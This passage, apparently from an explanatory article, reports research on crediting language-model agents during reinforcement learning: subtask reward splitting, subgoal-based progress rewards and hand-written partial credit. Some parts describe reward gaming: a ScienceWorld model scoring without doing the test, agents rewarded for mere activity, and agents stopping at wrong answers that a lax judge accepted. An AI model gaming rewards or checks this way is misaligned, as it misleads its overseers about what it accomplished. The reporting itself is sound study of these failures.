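$$r_k = R\,\frac{g_k - 1}{\sum_j (g_j - 1)}.$$

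Suppose the first attempt above scores 1 for collecting equipment and 5 for interpretation, and the second scores the reverse. Each attempt's 0.4 goes entirely to the subtask it did well. The group average for each subtask is 0.2, so the second attempt is 0.2 above average at collecting equipment and 0.2 below average at interpretation. Training applies each difference mainly to the actions around the turn that decided the subtask's outcome.

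The shares always add up to $R$, so the model can't increase its total reward by grading itself generously. But if every attempt in a group earns zero, there is no reward to split, so splitting doesn't help. In a separate step for failures, the model writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and tries again from that point, and the new attempt is added to the group.

The split can also penalise good work. Suppose one attempt does both subtasks perfectly and earns 1, while another collects the equipment perfectly but misinterprets the result and earns 0.8. The first attempt's share for collecting equipment is only 0.5, because half of its reward goes to interpretation, while the second attempt's share is the full 0.8. The first attempt therefore counts as below average at a subtask it did perfectly.

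Terzolo and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model scored 11.5 points higher with it than with GRPO on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake, in which the model must cross a grid without falling into holes. The 95% confidence intervals were 9.8 to 13.3 and 7.0 to 12.8, but they cover only the choice of test tasks, not variation between training runs. The method gave no clear gain on HotpotQA, which requires several searches to answer a question, or on DeepResearch, which requires a long report with sources.

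Terzolo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much the subtasks varied. In ScienceWorld, the model often did well at one subtask and badly at another, and the deciding turns ranged from about the second to the thirteenth. In the two tasks without a clear gain, performance on the subtasks tended to rise and fall together, so dividing the reward added little information.

The gains of 11.5 and 9.8 points can't be credited to the subtasks alone, because they also include the effects of the second attempts and of extra training on the successful ones. Terzolo and colleagues trained a version with second attempts but no split, yet they measured both gains against plain GRPO. The extra work made each FrozenLake training step take 2.4 times as long, but ScienceWorld steps took 11% less time because a second attempt there could skip most of a long experiment.

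The researchers needed several tries to write a good list of subtasks for each task. They recommend naming stages that happen at different times, such as planning a search and then extracting the evidence. When the list named general skills instead, such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to pick the same deciding turn for all of them.

They also had to correct ScienceWorld's built-in partial credit. In tasks such as testing whether an object conducts electricity, a model could earn points by choosing the object and moving it to an answer box without doing the test. They cut the reward to a quarter of its value when a model earned at least half the points on such a task without taking any experimental action.

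### Subgoals from a larger model

A language model can also write the subgoals. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to do tasks on websites such as online shops and GitLab, a site for managing code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the subgoals for each task, using two examples that the researchers had chosen for each kind of site. For example, the subgoals for opening the first item on a GitLab to-do list were to log in, go to the list, review it and open the item. Gemini also judged which subgoals an attempt had completed.

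Attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded 79% of the time, so the subgoals were a useful guide, but only 60% of successful attempts completed them all. Wang and colleagues found that some successful attempts had taken a valid route that skipped a subgoal. A reward that required every subgoal would have discouraged those routes.

They instead trained a second network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewarded the model for increases in the estimate. They made this network's training examples from successful attempts, assuming that progress rises steadily from one completed subgoal to the next. If an attempt completes the first of three subgoals at turn 2 and the second at turn 4, its progress at turn 3 is halfway between one third and two thirds, or 0.5.

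Gemma's success rate on 165 test tasks was 6.4% at first and 30.9% after it learned from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 35% without the progress reward and 43.0% with it, so the subgoals account for about 8 of the nearly 37 points gained. The comparison with and without the progress reward averages three trials. Subgoals also helped without training. Gemini's success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1% when it checked its progress against a list of subgoals as it worked.

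Gemma got stuck partway in about 33% of attempts after learning from demonstrations alone, but in only about 21% after training with the progress reward. However, it stopped at the wrong page or with the wrong answer more often, in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues saw this tendency in all the agents they trained. They partly blame the model that judged success during training, which often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not whether its answer was correct.

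They also point out that the progress reward does little to help an agent that can't reach the first subgoal. Gemma had already learned from demonstrations and could usually start a task, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a model that can't start one.

### Credit for activity

A model can learn something from partial credit without learning the task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. The model worked by typing commands, and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. It practised on about 280 bugs and almost never fixed one. Within 30 training steps, its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens (words or pieces of words).

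Over several later versions, Verma changed the training settings and added hand-written partial credit for signs of work, such as running commands, producing output and changing the code. Failed attempts now earned different rewards from one another, and the last version remained stable for 146 steps. But its average reward fell from 0.196 to 0.181, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model got no better at fixing bugs. Verma concludes that the partial credit rewarded activity instead of fixing bugs. With so few successes, rewards within most groups probably differed only because of the partial credit, so giving it less weight would hardly have helped.

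The partial credit may not have been the only problem. Verma also blames the model's limited ability and the small number of bugs, and the last version changed five settings at once, so that run doesn't show how much each cause mattered. A better reward would also have been hard to write. Hu and colleagues could measure progress exactly, since their program had created the damage and kept the original records. The tests for a real bug show whether a repair works, but they may all fail until the repair is nearly complete.
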